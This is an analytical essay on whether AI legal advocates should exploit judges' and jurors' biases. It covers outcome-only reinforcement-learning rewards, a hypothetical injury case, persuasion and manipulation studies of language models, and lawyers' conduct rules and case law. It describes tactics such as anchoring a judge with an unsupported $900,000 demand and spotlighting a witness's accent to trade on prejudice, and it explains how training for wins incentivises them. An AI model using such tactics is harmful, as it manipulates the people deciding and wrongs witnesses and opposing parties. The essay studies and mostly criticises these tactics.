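# Should AI Advocates Exploit the Known Biases of Human Decision Makers?

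## AI advocates, the people they address and four kinds of tailoring

An AI advocate is an AI system that argues, files documents or bargains to win an outcome for a person or organisation, called its principal. The decision maker is the human it tries to persuade, who may be a judge or juror, a claims reviewer at an insurer, a member of a grant panel, or the other side in a negotiation. Human lawyers and negotiators have always studied the people they have to convince, including their weaknesses. An AI advocate can learn the same things from records of past decisions or from its own wins and losses. Whether it should act on that knowledge is partly a moral and legal question and partly one about how developers train such systems.

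AI advocates already have some wins, mostly in small matters. In June 2026 Garfield AI, a British law firm that provides its services through AI, helped a freelancer recover unpaid fees from a hospitality business. She used it to write the letters that precede a lawsuit and to prepare and issue the claim, and the county court at Wandsworth awarded £7,000, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026). A human barrister joined shortly before the trial. In Australia, a computer science teacher at Macquarie University took a dispute over his casual contract to the Fair Work Commission without a lawyer and won with the help of AI. Monash Lens' *An 'AI legal team' has won its first case* reports that an AI tool first alerted him to the possibility of a permanent post.

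Some judges want AI kept out of the hearing itself. In November 2026 Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in Illinois, barred lawyers and self-represented litigants from using AI while presenting argument or during trial. *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that she imposed the ban because a lawyer had paused after each of her questions to type into a chatbot and then read out the reply.

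Other lawyers expect AI to do much more. *Real-Time AI Advocacy* (Murray, 2026) describes an "AI Litigation Agent" to which a lawyer would give a high-level goal, such as preparing to question the opposing side's engineering expert. Without further instruction, the agent would analyse the expert's report, find unsupported claims, draft the questions and produce charts to go with them. Murray also lists improving by analysing the outcomes of their own actions as a general trait of such agents. In litigation, the most obvious outcome is whether the principal won.

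### Rewarding a system for winning

An AI system trained by reinforcement learning makes many attempts at a task, and a program or a person gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Nobody has to tell the system how to succeed, and the training does not directly encourage qualities that have no effect on the reward.

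An outcome-only reward depends on winning, or on how far the decision maker's beliefs moved, and ignores how the system brought this about. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used a reward of this sort. They had one language model play the prosecutor in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and had another play the juror. After each of three arguments the juror model reported its probability of conviction, a number between 0 and 1. The prosecutor's reward was

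r = (μ₃ − μ₀) + 0.1f

where μ₀ is the juror's probability at the start, μ₃ is the probability after the third argument, and f is a score for giving the answer in the right format. Suppose the juror starts at 0.1 and ends at 0.8. The prosecutor earns 0.7 plus the small format term. It earns that 0.7 if it set out the evidence well, and it earns the same 0.7 if it invented a witness or hit on a trick of presentation that happens to work on this juror. As Wei and colleagues observe, nothing in such an objective distinguishes the acceptable strategies from the others.

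Decision makers differ, and under an outcome-only reward those differences are worth something to the advocate. Write W(a, j) for the expected result of argument a before decision maker j. An advocate that knows nothing about j can do no better than pick the argument with the best average result. An advocate that has a profile of j can pick the best argument for that person. Averaged over decision makers, the second advocate does at least as well:

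average over j of [max over a of W(a, j)] ≥ max over a of [average over j of W(a, j)]

The two sides are equal only if some single argument is best before everybody.

Suppose an advocate is equally likely to appear before either of two judges. If it opens with a very large demand, it can expect an award of $300,000 from the first judge and $180,000 from the second, who dislikes inflated claims. If it opens with a plain account of events, it can expect $200,000 from the first and $210,000 from the second. Without profiles of the judges, its best policy is to always open with the large demand, for an average of $240,000. With profiles, it can match the opening to the judge and average $255,000. The extra $15,000 comes from knowing the judge, and it arises in the same way whether the judges differ in how they read the law or in whom they are prejudiced against.

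This shows only that the incentive exists. A given system may never learn the better arguments, or one argument may suit nearly everyone. But if a developer supplies profiles and rewards only results, training favours using the profiles and doesn't limit which parts the system uses.

### One case, four moves

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse worker's hand went into a conveyor, and his employer admits fault. The only open question is the sum for his pain and suffering, which a judge will set without a jury under a statute on workplace injuries. An AI advocate acts for the worker, and a human lawyer speaks in court from its drafts. The record, mainly the medical notes and testimony, supports an award of about $200,000.

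The $200,000 stands for an approximate figure that a careful person could connect to the evidence. In *Gregory v. Chohan*, a wrongful-death case that the Supreme Court of Texas decided in 2023, Justice Jimmy Blacklock wrote that pricing emotional injuries "will never be a matter of mathematical precision", and physical pain is hardly easier to price. The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Should Juries Decide Noneconomic Damages Awarded to Family Members* quotes the passage.

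Companies already sell profiles of named judges, and the advocate has one for this judge, with four entries. Each entry suggests a move.

| Entry in the profile | The advocate's move | Kind of tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| She reads statutes by their text | Lead the legal argument with the statute's text | To a legal outlook |
| She likes a short chronology | Open the written facts with a one-page chronology | To a working preference |
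| She awards more when someone names a large figure first | Open the hearing with a demand for $900,000, which nothing in the record supports | To a cognitive bias |
| She gives less credit to witnesses with a foreign accent | Draw attention to the accent of the employer's main witness | To a prejudice |

Tailoring means changing an argument to suit a particular decision maker, and the word implies neither approval nor blame.

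A legal outlook is a view about what makes a legal argument good. A judge who reads statutes by their text gives more weight to the ordinary meaning of the words than to what the legislature hoped to achieve. If the worker has sound arguments both from the text and from the legislature's purpose, the advocate puts the textual one first and shortens the other. GK Ganesan, a Malaysian lawyer, has described something similar in an American copyright case. He said the defence used predictive AI to study the judge's record and then argued statutory interpretation because she liked the subject. He was speaking at the launch of a legal AI product, and Free Malaysia Today's *AI could identify biases of judges in future, says lawyer* gives no support for the claim beyond his word, so his account is more useful as an illustration of such tailoring than as evidence that it happened.

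A working preference concerns how the judge likes to take in material, regardless of her views on the law. The chronology contains the same facts as a longer narrative would, in an order she finds easy to follow. With AI, this kind of tailoring takes very little time or effort. Murray notes that current systems can turn a description of the facts into timelines and courtroom visuals within minutes, work that used to take designers days. An advocate could just as easily prepare a different version for every reader.

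A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgment. The bias in the $900,000 example is anchoring, in which an initial figure or framing pulls a later judgment toward it, even when that figure or framing is irrelevant. Experiments have found anchoring in judges as well as in lay people. If this judge would have settled on $200,000 without the demand but awards $300,000 after hearing it, she has added $100,000 without learning anything more about the worker's hand.

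The prejudice concerns the employer's main witness, a supervisor who testifies that the worker was lifting boxes again within two months. If the judge believes him, the award falls. He speaks with a foreign accent, which has no bearing on whether he saw what he describes. To exploit this accent, the advocate drafts questions that make him repeat several answers, and it mentions in its written closing that his testimony was at times hard to follow.

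An advocate exploits a bias when it chooses a move because it works through a decision maker's error or prejudice rather than through a reason bearing on the case. The demand and the questions about the accent both do this. Anchoring with the demand costs the employer money, while asking about the accent also treats the supervisor as less believable because of how he speaks.

### All four moves without a false statement

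A rule against lying, which would fit the honesty that AI developers already try to train for, does not separate the acceptable moves from the unacceptable ones, because none of them requires a false statement. The advocate quotes the statute accurately, and the dates in the chronology are right. The demand for $900,000 is a request that the worker does make. The advocate would be lying if it wrote that the medical evidence showed a loss of $900,000, or if it cited an award that no court made, but the anchor works without either. The supervisor did repeat himself, as anyone can check in the transcript.

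*Gregory v. Chohan* shows how a lawyer can try to anchor a jury with accurate numbers. The case arose from a highway pile-up in which four people died. In closing argument, a lawyer for two of the families mentioned a $71 million fighter jet and a $186 million painting by Mark Rothko. He then suggested that the trucking company pay two cents, for each of three people killed, for each of the 650 million miles its trucks had driven that year, a total of $39 million. The jury's combined verdict was $38.8 million. One verdict cannot prove what moved the jurors, though the two amounts are close. Blacklock called the tactic "unsubstantiated anchoring" and found no other discernible basis for the amount. The court objected that the numbers had no rational connection to the families' loss, an objection that did not depend on any of them being false.

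*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment at Google DeepMind, defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's capacity to reason, either by exploiting biases or by misrepresenting information. One group of participants talked with a language model that had a hidden goal, such as winning them over to a public policy, and had been told not to invent misinformation or deceive. A second group talked with a model that had been explicitly told to use manipulative tactics. In the policy conversations, another model checked each response for eight manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the model had been told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had been told not to deceive. The most frequent cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and disparagement of other people or groups,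 none of which requires a false statement. The 8.8% is not the rate of honest manipulation, because the eight cues leave out anchoring and include false promises, which do involve untruth. But it does show that a model can still manipulate a good deal when told not to deceive.

Researchers who classify persuasion tactics also disagree about biases. Wei and colleagues classed 11 of the 42 strategies on their list as misaligned because they distort the facts or coerce the listener. The 31 they classed as aligned include anchoring, priming, framing and playing to confirmation bias. The $900,000 demand is therefore acceptable persuasion under their scheme, but it looks like manipulation under the definition used by Akbulut and colleagues. None of the 11 misaligned strategies describes drawing attention to a witness's accent. Wei and colleagues built the list for a different purpose and do not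 present it as exhaustive, but a developer who used it to train the worker's advocate would not penalise any of the four moves.

Awareness is another possible test, but it does not clearly separate the $900,000 figure from the chronology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a common definition of manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and contrasts it with honest, rational argument that leads people to beliefs they authentically endorse. The judge probably does not notice that the $900,000 figure influences her. But she probably also does not know that the advocate chose the chronology because of her profile, and few people would object to the chronology on that ground.

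### Borderline cases

The four moves are deliberately kept distinct here, but real advocacy often mixes them. Vivid but accurate testimony is perhaps the hardest mixture to classify. Suppose the worker truthfully tells the judge that he can no longer fasten his daughter's coat. This is relevant, since Blacklock's opinion, in a part that two other justices joined, treats evidence of the "nature, duration, and severity" of suffering as bearing on the amount of an award. Yet *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative tactics in language models, points to research in which emotional framing sways judgment through cues other than the merits. The testimony about the coat informs the judge about the injury, but it may well also raise the award by more than the information warrants. The balance presumably shifts toward this second effect if the advocate returns to the coat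 five times, or saves it for last because the judge's profile indicates that she awards more when she is upset.

The line between supported and unsupported figures is also unclear. An opening demand of $900,000 has no support in the worker's record, but a demand of $350,000 is harder to classify. In *Gregory v. Chohan*, the Texas justices agreed that jets and paintings were improper yardsticks but disagreed about what a proper one would be. Three of them wanted a rational connection between the evidence and the amount, which a lawyer's argument could supply. Justice John Devine, joined by one colleague, replied that no plaintiff could ever show it, because pain is "impossible to objectively quantify". Justice Bland thought it was difficult to state any workable standard, particularly for anguish that does not stem from a physical injury, and would have left the matter for a later case. Anyone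 who wants to label an AI advocate's demands as supported or unsupported faces the same disagreement.

Even the chronology can mislead. A one-page version has to omit things, and the advocate could leave out the three months in which the worker skipped his physiotherapy. Every line on the page would still be accurate, but the advocate would be using the judge's liking for brevity as an excuse to hide a weakness in the case.

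A lawyer who knows nothing about the judge will sometimes ask a witness with an accent to repeat an answer because it was hard to hear. Two advocates could therefore make the same request and leave identical transcripts, one because the court reporter had missed the answer and the other because the profile predicted how hearing the accent again would affect the judge.

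## What professional rules let human advocates do

The professional rules for lawyers mainly govern what a lawyer says and what the lawyer knows when saying it. They strictly limit falsehood and, to some extent, irrelevance, but they mostly don't regulate a lawyer's reasons. For example, two lawyers may have quite different reasons for asking a witness with an accent to repeat an answer, and the rules mostly don't cover those reasons. They also hardly restrict choosing a true and relevant point because it will work on a particular judge.

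The usual source of professional rules for lawyers in the United States is the *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (1983) of the American Bar Association, the country's largest association of lawyers. The Model Rules bind nobody until a state adopts them, usually with changes. Under the Kansas Supreme Court's *Kansas Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), for example, any violation is a ground for discipline. The preamble to the Model Rules describes an advocate who "zealously asserts the client's position under the rules of the adversary system". Because advocates are partisan by default, they may generally use any tactic that no rule forbids, and their clients may well expect them to.

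In the warehouse case, the human lawyer who speaks in court must follow the rules no matter who thought of the move. The table applies six of these rules to the four moves. Its entries are interpretations of the rules' text, not court rulings.

| Model Rule | Statute's text first; one-page chronology | Opening demand for $900,000 | Drawing attention to the accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1: no frivolous claims | Permits | Probably permits | Does not cover it |
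| 3.3: candor to the court | Permits, if the lawyer also cites adverse authority | Permits | Permits |
| 3.4(e): relevance at trial | Permits | Leaves open | Forbids only if the lawyer has no reasonable belief in its relevance |
| 3.5: improper influence | Permits | Permits, unless another law forbids it | Permits, unless another law forbids it |
| 4.1: truthfulness to others | Permits | Permits | Permits |
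| 8.4: misconduct | Permits | Leaves open | Probably forbids, in states with the clause on discrimination |

### Rules about truth

Rule 3.1 requires every claim or defence to have a non-frivolous basis in law and fact. The worker easily meets this requirement, since he has a real injury and his employer admits fault. It is hard to call the excess over $200,000 frivolous in itself, because pain has no market price and the rule concerns claims and issues more than amounts.

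Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal* sets out the duty of candor, a lawyer's duty not to mislead a court. Under the rule, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law, or offer evidence that the lawyer knows to be false. The lawyer must also disclose authority from the controlling jurisdiction that is directly adverse to the client if the other side has not cited it.

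This last duty limits even the textual argument. Suppose the state's highest court once read the workplace statute more narrowly than its wording suggests, and the employer's lawyer has missed the decision. The worker's lawyer must cite it, even though this judge favors plain text. Meagan Cauda and Dana Hrelic, two Connecticut lawyers writing in Family Advocate in 2026, advise disclosing cases that would weaken or defeat the client's argument, but not every unhelpful case. They also note that lawyers have some latitude to exaggerate the strength of a case or to "spin" evidence. The $900,000 demand is well within that latitude.

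The duty to disclose adverse authority covers law, not facts. When both sides are present, a lawyer generally need not volunteer the weak points in the client's evidence, so the chronology could probably leave out the three months of skipped physiotherapy. The employer's lawyer has the medical notes and can raise the gap. But under a comment to the District of Columbia's version of the rule, published by the D.C. Bar, failing to disclose something can sometimes amount to an affirmative misrepresentation. Omitting the three months would come close to that on a page headed "Complete treatment history", though probably not on one headed "Key events".

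Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements of material fact or law to anyone other than the client, including the other side in a negotiation. Under the rule's comment, estimates of value and a party's stated intentions about an acceptable settlement are, by convention, ordinarily not treated as statements of material fact. The worker's lawyer could open settlement talks at $900,000 and say that the worker will never take less than $600,000, even though he would gladly take $200,000. The convention presumably rests on the idea that negotiators expect such figures and discount them, but anchoring is a bias because people often discount too little.

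The duty of candor in Rule 3.3 applies to dealings with a "tribunal", a term that covers courts, arbitrators and agencies that adjudicate. An insurer's own claims reviewer is not a tribunal, and neither is a typical grant panel. Rule 4.1 still bars a lawyer from lying to them, but Rule 3.3 does not require the lawyer to point out legal authority that supports the other side.

### Rules about relevance, influence and prejudice

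Under Rule 3.4(e), a lawyer at trial may not mention anything that the lawyer does not reasonably believe is relevant or that admissible evidence will not support (American Bar Association, *Fairness to Opposing Party & Counsel*, 2022). The law firm Stinson, answering a question about evidence meant to portray an opponent as a "scumbag", explains that the lawyer must be able to give a basis for believing the evidence is admissible.

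A lawyer who asked the questions only so that the judge would hear the supervisor's accent could state no proper basis for them. But a lawyer could say that the answers were unclear, and that would be hard to disprove. The rule also bars personal opinions about a witness's credibility or the justness of a cause, and the Minnesota Legislature publishes the same wording in that state's version. So the lawyer may not write "I did not believe him", but may write that the supervisor repeated six answers.

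It is less clear whether Rule 3.4(e) bars the $900,000 demand. The sum could be a matter that no admissible evidence will support, which the rule prohibits mentioning, or a conclusion the lawyer draws from the evidence, which the rule doesn't cover. In either case, the rule applies only "in trial", so it doesn't cover settlement letters or insurance appeals.

Rule 3.5 deals directly with influence on judges and jurors, but it relies on other sources to define which means of influence are forbidden. The text in Criminal Defense Wiki's *American Bar Association Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2010) forbids seeking to influence them "by means prohibited by law". The comment in the Alabama Rules of Professional Conduct's *Impartiality and Decorum of the Tribunal* refers to criminal law and the code of judicial conduct. The rest of the rule, as given in the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Impartiality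 and Decorum of the Tribunal* (1985), covers private communication with judges and jurors, and disruption of the proceedings.

Alabama's comment describes the advocate's function as presenting evidence and argument "so that the cause may be decided according to law", which fits badly with exploiting a bias. But comments guide interpretation, and a lawyer who names a high figure has not bribed or threatened anyone. The rule also does not stop lawyers from studying the decision maker. The ABA's Formal Opinion 466 (2014) allows a lawyer to view jurors' public posts online, as long as the lawyer does not contact them. A French statute, by contrast, restricts the profiling of named judges.

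Rule 8.4 defines misconduct to include dishonesty, fraud, deceit and misrepresentation, in paragraph (c), and conduct prejudicial to the administration of justice, in paragraph (d). An unusually strict disciplinary body might use paragraph (d) against deliberate anchoring, but that paragraph's wording is vague, and a lawyer disciplined under it could fairly complain of having had no warning.

Paragraph (g), which the ABA added in 2016, comes closest to forbidding the fourth move. It prohibits discrimination and harassment in the practice of law on grounds that include ethnicity and national origin, and courts in employment cases have long treated accent as closely tied to national origin. It covers a lawyer who "knows or reasonably should know" that the conduct is discriminatory, so a lawyer can violate it without having considered the question. But many states have not adopted it, and it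 exempts legitimate advocacy. The worker's lawyer would argue that testing whether a witness is intelligible is legitimate advocacy, and in some cases that would be true.

### Naming a figure in Texas and Georgia

Courts and legislatures have gone further than the ethics rules in restricting anchors. In *Gregory v. Chohan*, a lawyer compared damages to the prices of a fighter jet and a Rothko painting. Bland thought the six justices' agreement that such comparisons were improper was enough to set the award aside. In the lead opinion, Blacklock (2023) reasoned that knowing the price of a jet doesn't help jurors determine what would compensate a family, and only gets them thinking in the same order of magnitude.

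Blacklock also relied on a Texas procedural rule that confines closing argument strictly to the evidence and to the other side's arguments. The same rule lets a judge step in without waiting for an objection. The court ordered a new trial for the one family still in the appeal, which had been awarded just over $15 million for grief and lost companionship. That family's own lawyer had not made the improper comparisons, but the lawyer for two other families had, and one jury had heard all the families' claims together.

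It is less clear that the decision applies to the $900,000 demand, which involves no comparison to a jet or a painting. The part of the opinion about comparisons had four votes. In a part with only three, Blacklock added that a lawyer may not simply assert, however sincerely, that an amount is reasonable, because "one party's genuine belief is no rational basis for a judgment". By that standard, an unexplained demand does not support an award of $900,000.

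But the worker's lawyer does not need an award of $900,000. If the demand moves the judge from $200,000 to $300,000, the lawyer can defend the result on appeal with the medical notes and the testimony, without mentioning the demand. An appeal court that checks whether the evidence supports an award will catch extreme results but will probably miss a moderate push within the range the evidence allows.

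An advocate also cannot justify a figure just by deriving it from another number in the record. Chohan's lawyer had asked the jury to use economic losses as a reference point. Blacklock rejected such unexamined ratios in wrongful-death cases because they imply that the family of a well-paid person grieves more. He accepted that economic losses could sometimes be informative, such as when a long hospital stay increased both the bills and the family's distress.

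Devine, concurring in *Gregory v. Chohan*, argued that no plaintiff could meet Blacklock's standard. Even if pain could be measured in units, and a person who suffers a hundred units should receive ten times as much as a person who suffers ten, neither award could be set without knowing what one unit is worth. Devine would leave that choice to the jury's common sense and community values, and have judges correct manifestly unjust awards. Quentin Brogdon, a former president of the Texas Trial Lawyers Association, told The Texas Lawbook that it would take years of appellate opinions to work out what lawyers may say.

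The easy cases, at least, are still easy to decide. In *Alonzo v. John*, a lawyer had cited a $90 million van Gogh and the salaries of athletes and chief executives. The Texas Supreme Court remarked in a footnote that these anchors were "of the same ilk", according to the law firm Bracewell (2024).

Georgia put a similar limit into a statute. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Georgia Tort Reform Laws Bring Significant Changes* describes the target as tactics such as citing an athlete's pay or the price of a work of art. The House passed the bill by 91 votes to 82, according to *Georgia Legislature Passes Landmark Tort Reform Bill* by the American Tort Reform Association, which supported it. Governor Brian Kemp signed it on April 21, 2025, after vocal opposition from some House Democrats, according to Alston & Bird (2025), another law firm.

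Georgia law already required arguments about the value of pain to conform to the evidence. The Georgia General Assembly's *S.B. 68* adds rules about content and timing in trials over bodily injury or death:

- A lawyer may put a value on noneconomic damages only after the evidence has closed, and at the first opportunity to argue damages.
- The argument must be "rationally related to the evidence of noneconomic damages" and may not refer to unconnected objects or values.
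- A lawyer who speaks both first and last may not save the figure for the last speech, or change it there.

The worker's advocate would break the timing rule by opening the hearing with a figure, and the content rule by choosing $900,000. But Georgia's legislators wrote the statute with juries in mind. It measures these damages by the "enlightened conscience of an impartial jury", and its remedies concern things said in front of jurors, so it may not help much when a judge sets the award alone.

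The timing rule deals with a different problem from the jets and paintings. In *Barker v. Grier*, a lawyer for an injured woman first suggested $500 a day in his final speech, when the defence could no longer answer. About 1,000 days had passed since the accident, so the total came to $500,000, and the jury awarded $450,000. On appeal, Fabbri and Fanter (2025), in *Reply Brief of Appellant/Defendant Marquiz Barker*, argued that the new statute applied to the pending case and that the jury had plainly started from the lawyer's number. The other side replied that the statute did not undo a trial held before it took effect, and that any error was harmless because the defence had a full chance to argue about damages.

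Fabbri and Fanter were arguing for a client, and two similar amounts don't prove that one caused the other. They also said that, on the evidence alone, the jury was as likely to award $500 as $5 million. If they were even roughly right, the jurors had very little to guide them besides the only figure they heard. Letting the other side answer would at least give jurors a second figure.

### Appeals to sympathy and to prejudice

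American courts also forbid the "golden rule" argument, in which a lawyer asks jurors to put themselves in the plaintiff's place and award what they would want for themselves. The courts reason that a juror who does this stops being neutral and decides from personal interest instead of the evidence. In *Caudle v. District of Columbia* (2013), a federal appeals court threw out a verdict for police officers in a retaliation suit because their lawyer had repeatedly asked jurors to imagine themselves in the officers' position.

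Courts disagree about how far the prohibition goes. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi has applied it only to damages, allowing the argument on whether someone acted reasonably. The *Caudle* court applied it to liability as well. The prohibition may also have limited effect, because listeners can imagine themselves in someone's place without being asked. When the worker testifies that he cannot fasten his daughter's coat, a listener may think of their own child without any prompting from the advocate.

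A court can instead change what decision makers know when they decide. Georgia's statute allows parties in most injury cases to demand a trial in two phases, with fault decided first and damages second. Jones Day's *Georgia Enacts Major Tort Reform Legislation* (2025) suggests that this may stop sympathy for a badly injured plaintiff from affecting the finding of fault. One advantage of a two-phase trial is that nobody needs to find out why a lawyer dwelt on the injury. It would not help the warehouse employer, who has admitted fault.

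The Supreme Court of Washington State has dealt with appeals to prejudice without requiring proof of the lawyer's intent. In *Henderson v. Thompson* (2022), a Black woman sued over a car crash, and the defence lawyer called her "combative" and "confrontational" in front of the jury. The court held that a trial judge must hold a hearing if an objective observer, aware of implicit bias, could view race as a factor in the verdict. At that hearing, the winning side must prove that race was not a factor.

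This test could catch the questions about the supervisor's accent, if a court extended it to ethnicity and to cases that a judge decides alone. It would treat identical transcripts alike, whatever the lawyers intended. That also opens it to criticism, because a lawyer who really could not hear a witness might hesitate to say so. When the US Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2023, Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, warned that the decision could put a lawyer opposing a Black party under special and crippling restrictions.

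### What bar guidance on AI covers

The ABA's ethics committee issued its first opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. It applies existing duties of competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, candor, supervision and reasonable fees. *Legal Ethics of AI Snake Oil*, a review essay from the Michigan Law Review, recounts the opinion's view that lawyers can usually learn what competence requires by studying the technology themselves or consulting someone who knows it better. On candor, the opinion calls for lawyers to check AI output before filing it and to correct false statements, missing authority and misleading arguments. "Misleading" might conceivably cover an anchor, but the opinion's examples concern errors about law and fact.

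The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaced its 2023 guidance and covers autonomous systems in more detail. At the request of the state's supreme court, it addresses agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks without a prompt at each step. Lawyers may not let such a system file documents, communicate with a court or make representations on their behalf without supervision. They remain responsible for every output and must supervise a system more closely the more autonomy it has.

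The State Bar of California's guidance does bear on tailoring in one passage, where the Bar tells lawyers to keep control of strategic decisions and warns that agentic systems may shape those decisions through automated processes. Opening with $900,000 and asking the supervisor to repeat himself are both strategic decisions. A lawyer who adopted them from a draft without asking why they were there would neglect this duty. But a lawyer who asked, learned that the profile predicted a larger award, and approved them would satisfy it.

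The Californian guidance uses the word "bias" only for bias in the AI's own output, for example when it screens job applicants or clients. Cauda and Hrelic's discussion of AI in Family Advocate deals with false research and mentions a database that then listed 398 cases of improper AI use from US states. None of these texts addresses an AI system that exploits a decision maker's bias. The omission is understandable, since a court can check whether a citation exists much more easily than it can check why a draft opens with a particular number.

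The closest the ABA has come to addressing this question is Formal Opinion 517 (2025), on jury selection. Under the opinion, a lawyer violates Rule 8.4(g) by striking jurors if the lawyer knows, or reasonably should know, that the strikes amount to unlawful discrimination, even if AI software recommended them. But the opinion depends on separate law that prohibits discriminatory strikes, and no comparable law covers using anchoring on a judge.

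Using AI to study judges can also do good. *Legal Ethics of AI Snake Oil* cites the view that AI might reveal improper factors in judges' decisions. A lawyer who found that a judge discounts witnesses with foreign accents could ask the judge to step aside, or raise the pattern on appeal. But the bar guidance does not stop the lawyer from staying silent and benefiting from the bias when the other side's witnesses have accents.

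Much of this law also depends on a human state of mind. Rules 3.3 and 4.1 require knowledge, and Rule 3.4(e) concerns what the lawyer reasonably believes. An AI advocate might learn from its wins that certain questions help before certain judges, and pass those questions to a lawyer without explanation. If the lawyer sees only ordinary questions and sincerely believes they are relevant, the lawyer has probably broken none of these three rules, although the supervisor suffers the same harm as if a lawyer had planned it.

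### England and Wales

The conduct rules in England and Wales resemble the American ones. Solicitors may not mislead the court or others, by act or omission, and must point out cases and statutes that are likely to affect the outcome. They also may not abuse their position by taking unfair advantage of people, a rule broad enough that it might one day be applied to exploiting a bias. Barristers may not ask questions merely to insult, humiliate or annoy a witness. The word "merely" leaves the same loophole as Rule 3.4(e), because a barrister who can offer another reason for the question probably hasn't broken the rule.

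English procedure gives lawyers much less room to set an anchor. Judges, rather than juries, decide almost all injury claims, and they consult published guidelines that give ranges for pain and suffering by type of injury. A lawyer can still argue for the top of the range, and the range is itself an anchor, but it comes from past awards rather than one side's wishes. In *Ward v. James* (1966), the case that made juries rare in such claims, Lord Denning also rejected letting lawyers name figures to a jury. He feared that each side would name the most extreme figure it dared and the trial would become an auction.

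In dealing with AI, English courts, like American ones, have been concerned mainly with fabricated citations. In *Ayinde v. London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court warned lawyers about citing cases that do not exist and referred those involved to their regulators. The court did not discuss using AI to exploit a judge's biases.

### When no lawyer is involved

The Model Rules bind lawyers, and the Californian guidance makes a lawyer responsible for the AI. Garfield AI, the regulated law firm that helped the freelancer recover her fees, fits this arrangement. When the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved the firm in 2025, it said that named solicitors would remain accountable for it. The Australian teacher who used AI to win his employment case had no lawyer, so no professional was responsible for how the AI argued.

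In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes whoever signs a filing responsible for it, whether or not they are a lawyer. By signing, they certify after reasonable inquiry that the filing has no improper purpose, that its legal arguments are not frivolous, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or likely will. A judge can penalise someone who files invented cases, and having relied on a chatbot is a poor defence. But the duties to disclose adverse authority, avoid irrelevant matter and refrain from discrimination come from rules for lawyers, so an AI advocate working for a self-represented person operates under fewer restrictions than one drafting for a law firm.

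Judges can partly fill the gap with their own orders, as Rosenstengel did when she barred lawyers and self-represented litigants from using AI during argument. They can also cut off questions that dwell on an accent. Both remedies depend on the judge noticing the problem, which is hard when the appeal is to her own prejudice.

The developer is the other candidate, since it chose the reward and supplied the profile. Most American states forbid practising law without a licence, but those laws govern who may give legal services, not how fairly an advocate treats a decision maker. The Federal Trade Commission has used consumer law against one such company, DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". Its order, finalised in 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop making unsupported claims about what its product could do. The order protected DoNotPay's customers, and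 a judge or an opposing party would have had no claim under it, however the product had argued.

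## The arguments for and against exploiting a bias

Neither consumer law nor the rules for lawyers settle whether an AI advocate should exploit a bias, so the choice is largely left to the people who build and use the AI. Lawyers and philosophers developed most of the arguments they could rely on with human advocates in mind, and some of these arguments are considerably weaker when the advocate is a machine.

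### Loyalty to the client

The traditional defence of hard tactics is that a client deserves at least one person who is entirely on their side. Monroe Freedman, an American professor of legal ethics, took this further than most. In *Professional Responsibility of the Criminal Defense Lawyer* (1966), he argued that a lawyer may discredit a witness even when the lawyer knows the witness is telling the truth.

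Freedman's example is an innocent man on trial for robbery. One witness wrongly identifies him as the robber. Another, a nervous elderly woman who wears glasses, testifies that she saw him near the scene shortly before the robbery. The man has told his lawyer that she is right, but her evidence makes the mistaken identification more believable. Freedman would let the lawyer suggest that she is easily confused and has poor eyesight. This exploits a bias, because the lawyer wants the jurors to treat her nerves and her glasses as signs of a mistake she did not make. But a lawyer who went easy on her would leave the client worse off for having told the truth. Freedman thought lawyers had to choose between betraying a client's confidences and taking some part in deceiving the court, and that this choice was hardest in criminal cases, particularly when the accused is poor.

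Little of this applies to the warehouse worker, because a demand for $900,000 doesn't protect anything confidential and he doesn't face prison.

Charles Fried, a Harvard law professor, made a broader argument in a 1976 article that compared the lawyer to a "special purpose friend". Kennedy's (2025) tribute to Fried quotes his claim that justice is not everything and that people are "entitled to reserve a portion of our concern" for whomever they choose. A person may help a friend without first asking whether a stranger needs the help more, and Fried thought a lawyer may treat a client the same way.

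This argument depends on a person's freedom to decide whom to care about. A company that trains one system to serve thousands of strangers isn't exercising that freedom, and it is hard to see how the system is either. The client still has a real interest in loyal help, but that interest doesn't determine what the help may include. Fried himself distinguished injustices that the law permits, such as escaping a fair debt because the deadline to sue has passed, from wrongs that a lawyer commits personally, such as lying or humiliating a witness. Making the supervisor repeat himself so that the judge keeps hearing his accent looks like a personal wrong.

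The legal philosopher David Luban called lawyers' usual defence "the adversary system excuse". A lawyer justifies an act by the duties of the role, and the role by the system of opposing advocates. Luban argued that the excuse can be no stronger than the case for the system. Outside criminal defence, he thought the case was only that the system probably works about as well as the alternatives and would be costly to replace. An excuse that weak might cover small departures from ordinary morality, but it is a poor defence for seriously harming someone.

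In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) examined the claim by lawyers, managers and officials that their roles permit them to treat people in ways that would otherwise be wrong. He concluded that roles ordinarily cannot "mint" such permissions. One of his cases is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the king and then the revolutionaries who had the king beheaded. The case raises the question of whether accepting a profession means accepting "any action recommended by its rules" (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Session 26 Applbaum, “Professional Detachment”*). Applbaum also argued that an act's old description still applies after the act is given a new name, so a lawyer who misleads a judge and calls it zealous advocacy has still misled the judge.

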